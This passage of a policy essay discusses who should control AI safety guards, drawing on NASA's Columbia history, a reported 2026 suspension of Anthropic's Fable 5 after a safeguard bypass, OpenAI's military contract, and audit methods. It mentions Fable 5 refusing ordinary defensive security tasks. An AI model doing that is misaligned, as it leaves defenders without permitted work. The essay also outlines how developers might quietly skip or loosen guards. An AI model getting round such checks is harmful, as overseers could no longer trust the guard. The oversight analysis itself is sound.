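The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it, according to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. IEEE rates the modified form's financial independence as rigorous because the checkers have their own budget, but the National Academies point out that the money still comes from the organisation that pays the developers. A guard that a developer builds and tests with its own staff belongs in one of the bottom two rows.

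Separation also slows feedback. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that independent checkers found errors everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. But the farther the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

IEEE wrote its three tests for people who examine a product. A guard is part of the product, so only the people who control it can pass or fail them. People who check a product could pass all three tests without having any power to stop it, and they would then lack what Madison called constitutional means.

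### Safety staff without a veto

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's safety staff, who were supposed to provide "checks and balances", had kept quiet, and that the agency had got used to foam strikes without good engineering reasons.

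The board thought money was part of the explanation. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programs they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority, but NASA created one without that authority. Government auditors reported in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch, so that it could stop any launch. NASA had therefore received similar advice for years before Columbia's last flight.

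The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. In a public meeting transcript on the Department of Energy's website, one speaker said that making managers ask a separate body for waivers builds in "a balance of power". Exempting a customer from a guard, or raising its threshold, is a similar kind of waiver. A reported jailbreak is an anomaly, and someone has to decide whether it matters.

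NASA partly separated control of its technical oversight from the programs being overseen. By 2005 its chief engineer had a role in launch approval with independent management and funding, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). The agency at first gave this authority to individual experts across the organisation, then moved it into the ordinary engineering departments. Under the later rules, described in NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, programs don't fund the officials who hold this authority, and managers outside the program sign their appraisals. If an official refuses to waive one of the agency's requirements, the program has to accept the refusal, withdraw its request or appeal. On other decisions, a program manager may generally proceed "at risk" over an official's dissent while their superiors settle the matter. Senior managers reviewed the separate funding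 in 2018 and kept it, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

The arrangement was tested in 2006, when the shuttle program's managers decided to launch STS-121 and the engineering and safety side appealed because it was worried about foam again. The appeal reached NASA's administrator, who let the launch go ahead, and the crew came home safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), he says the process worked well, since a decision of that size deserved attention at the top. The objectors did force a decision at the top, which Columbia's safety staff never managed. But they had only a right of appeal, which is much weaker than the power to block a launch. The administrator who ruled on their appeal also had to answer for NASA's schedule and budget, which the board had wanted to keep away from safety decisions.

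### Who controls each part of a guard

A guard has at least six parts or functions that somebody has to control. The last column of this table is hypothetical:

| What someone controls | IEEE test | Developer's own guard | Guard bought from an outside firm | Guard under a separate institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the guard's internal numbers) | Technical | Developer | Developer, once it has a copy | Institution |
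| Policy | Technical and managerial | Developer | Developer or firm | Institution |
| Threshold | Managerial | Developer | Developer | Institution |
| Hosting | Managerial | Developer | Developer | Institution, or developer under inspection |
| Funding | Financial | Developer | Developer, through the contract | A fee or public budget that the developer can't cut |
| Findings | Managerial | Developer | Developer | Institution, which reports to others at the same time |

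An institution that controls only some of these may have little control over what the guard blocks. If it writes the policy and the developer sets the threshold, the developer can leave every rule in place and block almost nothing. If it sets the threshold and the developer hosts the guard, the developer can route some customers around it. Hosting is the hardest to separate, because every answer would have to wait for a result from an outsider's computer, and a probe can't work without activations from inside the guarded model.

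If one institution held the whole column, the developer could no longer loosen the guard alone. The guard would be the same program and give the same scores, but the institution would be the check, using the guard much as a court uses a bailiff. The institution would still need a reason to resist and a preference for a noticeably stricter rule than the developer's.

### The suspension of Fable 5

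In June 2026 the US government used its powers over exports to force a developer to tighten a guard. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company, it had told the government about the model several times beforehand and heard no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

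That evening the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a less guarded version of the same model. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. The government let selected American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the controls were in place.

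Several parties shared the work:

| Task | Who did it | Relation to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | Amazon's researchers | Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers |
| Deciding that it was serious | Administration officials | Outside the company, which disagreed |
| Stopping the model | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Outside, with the force of law |
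| Building the repair | Anthropic, with help from the government and Amazon | Mostly inside |
| Testing the repair | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Outside, but part of the Commerce Department |
| Blocking the technique afterwards | The new classifier | Anthropic owns it and runs it |

The classifier restrained users, as guards normally do. People at Amazon and in the government restrained Anthropic. Amazon had the information and the government had the power, and Anthropic could not dismiss either. The government also answers to voters and courts. Together they had most of what Madison wanted in a check, though the government learned of the problem only because a private company chose to call.

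The government may still have made a bad decision. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

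Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, but others largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the capabilities in the report are "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

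In the government's favour, a guard that fails on a fairly harmless request may also fail on a dangerous one. Officials who had known about the report for a day couldn't rule that out, and Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as better than any other at attacking software. This is a better argument for a short pause to test the guard than for an eighteen-day ban.

The test results don't explain the government's decisions very well either. CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic, which says the agency's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that includes the old safeguards, the verdict can't explain why the government stopped the model with the old guard and allowed it with the new one. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce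 Secretary Howard Lutnick pointed instead to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks.

Amazon's motives are also unclear. It invests in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning more believable. But it is also a large cloud company with many government customers, and it had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Madison expected private interests to do a public job, so his argument holds whichever motive Amazon had. But it requires that someone else be able to correct an informant who is wrong or self-serving, and nobody did so that weekend.

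### What the ban could buy

In the earlier example of a guard with strictness 8, a veto could keep the rule where it was but couldn't make it stricter. The government managed to get a stricter guard because it could take away something Anthropic wanted more. Suppose that a suspension costs a developer L a day and that the developer expects it to last T more days. It will agree to any tightening whose lasting cost c, in annoyed and departing customers, satisfies

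c < L × T

If L is 10 and T is 18, it will accept anything that costs it less than 180. This calculation doesn't include the danger of the bypass, so a government with this much leverage can get a stricter guard whether or not one is needed.

The burden in June fell partly on people who had done nothing wrong. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, some routine coding and debugging would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 while the company refined the new classifier. CyberScoop reported that security staff had already complained about Fable 5 refusing ordinary defensive tasks, and the new classifier probably made this worse. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about Amazon's report, the government made defenders' work harder to block something that attackers could get from several other models.

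### When the government is the customer

The government also buys AI models, and a guard on those models may have to restrain the government. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and has "full discretion" over the safeguards. OpenAI staff with security clearance take part in the work. If the Department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

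This guard comes closer to Madison's purpose than any other described so far, because it could help to control the government, whereas a guard over ordinary users helps to control the governed. OpenAI holds the weights, sets the threshold and hosts the guard, and the Department can't change any of this.

OpenAI can't easily find out what the Department is doing. Language the two sides added on 2 March bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. But a classifier can't detect the user's intentions. For example, an analyst might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones travel together. The phones could belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters, and the table may not show which. OpenAI's cleared staff might know more about the project, but only if the Department tells them.

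The contract is also narrower than the red line on weapons. It forbids the Department to let the system direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. For the remaining cases, OpenAI relies mostly on keeping the models in the cloud, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI also says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so the Department couldn't loosen the limits by changing its policy later. If a court would read the contract that way, the limits are a binding precommitment.

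In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger thezvi gave the published legal language little weight. He thought OpenAI's only meaningful safeguards were its technical controls, its choice of which model to deliver, and its right to pull out. He also thought the public might never see the contract terms behind these safeguards, and that the two sides were relying mainly on trust.

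OpenAI has some reason to use those safeguards, since its staff and other customers would be angry if it helped the military spy on Americans. But the Department pays OpenAI, so the arrangement fails the financial test. The government can also punish a supplier. It labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Sam Altman publicly opposed the label, calling it "an extremely scary precedent".

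Suppose that OpenAI would lose 5 units through lost business and retaliation if it ended the contract, and 20 if the public learned that it had tolerated a breach. Ending the contract is then better for OpenAI only if the chance of exposure is more than one in four, and in classified work the chance may well be lower.

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, meaning independently of the Department. Congress or the Department's inspector general might be able to verify this independently of OpenAI as well, but OpenAI mentions neither. People whose data the Department might analyse have no way to find out what the classifiers flagged.

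By June, the government was also acting as something like a licensing authority. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". A company that may need government approval for its next product has another reason not to cut off the government's access to its previous one.

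### Letting outsiders test the guard

A more modest form of outside control leaves the guard with the developer but lets outsiders examine it. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its most advanced models and the safeguards around them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government and hand over each new safeguard for testing. Many outside evaluations test only what a model can do, so including the guard is an improvement.

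In IEEE's tests, the government's testers can form their own view of the guard, but Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them, and Anthropic will supply much of the computing power for testing and joint research. This is roughly the integrated form, with a financial weakness. An outside evaluator embedded in a company is in a similar position. If somebody else employs and pays him, he is far more independent than IEEE's embedded staff, but he may come to share the assumptions of the people he works with.

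The testers' powers are less clear than their access. Anthropic did not promise to hold back a model if the testers disliked its guard, or to let them publish what they found. The arrangement was voluntary, so Anthropic could also withdraw from it. The government's real power was the threat of another ban, which doesn't depend on any test.

Someone also has to decide which jailbreaks are serious, the job the Columbia board wanted to give its technical authority. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

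The result depends heavily on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic hasn't yet explained. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak gets 0 for added capability because weaker models can do the same thing, 1 for breadth, and 3 for each of the other two. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks worrying, but multiplying them gives 0. So Anthropic and the government could have agreed on every score in June and still disagreed about the ban.

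A shared scale would at least let outsiders see where two parties disagree. But the companies writing it will also report each other's jailbreaks and have their own models judged by it. Each has an interest in making the scale lenient towards everyone, and they have little reason to represent people who never buy a model.

### Proving that the guard ran

Testing a guard before release doesn't prove that the developer ran the same guard afterwards. Outsiders could get better evidence in several steps, but each leaves a different gap.

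The developer could begin by publishing a hash of the guard's weights, policy and threshold. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The weights can stay private. An auditor who later receives the guard can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the developer registered, but not that anyone used it.

For that, the developer could log each exchange with the guard's score and what happened next, and publish a hash of the log each day so that it couldn't rewrite old entries. An auditor would pick n entries at random and run the registered guard on them again. If the developer had skipped the guard, or used a looser one, for a share q of the entries, the chance that at least one of them turns up in the sample is

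1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, checking about 300 entries gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching it. If q is 0.01%, he needs to check about 30,000. He also has to allow for small differences in the scores, because large models don't always produce the same numbers on different hardware. And he has to read private conversations or have a machine read them.

A dishonest developer could leave the unguarded exchanges out of the log. To detect this, the auditor might compare the log with billing records, or open ordinary accounts and send requests that the registered guard ought to block, much as restaurant and bank inspectors pose as customers. Test accounts work only if the developer can't recognise them, and they won't reveal an exemption privately given to somebody else.

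Special hardware can close part of this gap. Some chips can sign a statement of exactly which program they have loaded (remote attestation). An outsider who trusts the chip's maker can then check the statement without trusting the developer. The signed program has to include everything from the guard's input to the customer's screen. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifier correctly flagged an answer, but other software let some of it through anyway, so a signed statement covering only the classifier would have been accurate but of little use.

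Cryptographers can also prove that a program with registered weights gave a particular score, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the score, so for now the method suits small classifiers better than large ones. A probe is small, but the proof would also have to cover the activations it reads.

These methods provide information but not a veto. A developer could register a looser guard and prove, for each exchange, that it was running. Those who relied on the old guard would at least learn that it had been replaced, and the proof would be useful to any regulator, insurer or customer prepared to act on the change.

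### Capture, politics and delay

A separate institution may come to serve the developer it oversees. NASA's safety offices were separate on paper for decades, but the programs they oversaw kept funding them. An institution can also depend on developers for expertise, because few people understand how to attack a guard and developers employ many of them. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to embarrass it. Paying inspectors from a fixed public budget and requiring a waiting period before moving between inspection and developer jobs would help, but these rules would also make it harder to recruit good people.

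Putting the institution inside the government protects it from the developer but exposes it to politics. The administration that banned Fable 5 had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses a few months earlier. That doesn't prove the ban was a punishment, and the government later let the company resume sales. But Bove noted that another shutdown was now a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would no longer "screw with the White House". A government that can ban a model because its guard is too weak could also threaten a ban because the guard blocks something officials want. That threat would be the most direct way to defeat OpenAI's guard over the Department of War.

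In June, a single department imposed the controls, tested the repair and lifted the controls. Madison would probably have worried about that department as much as about Anthropic. Christopher Padilla, who ran export policy at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the June decision as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. There would be less room for abuse if the rules were published, if different officials ordered suspensions and tested the guard, and if the developer could appeal quickly to a court.

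Delay is the most practical objection. If an institution had to approve every change to a guard, and each approval took two weeks, a newly discovered jailbreak would keep working for two weeks after the developer had a repair ready. One way to reduce the problem, based on NASA's rule about proceeding at risk, would be to let the developer put an urgent change into effect at once. The change would lapse after, say, thirty days unless the institution had tested and approved it. If the retrained guard were looser somewhere else, the weakness would last for a month at most. Delaying commercial changes puts nobody in danger, so the developer would have to wait for approval before making changes such as raising a threshold or exempting a new group of customers.
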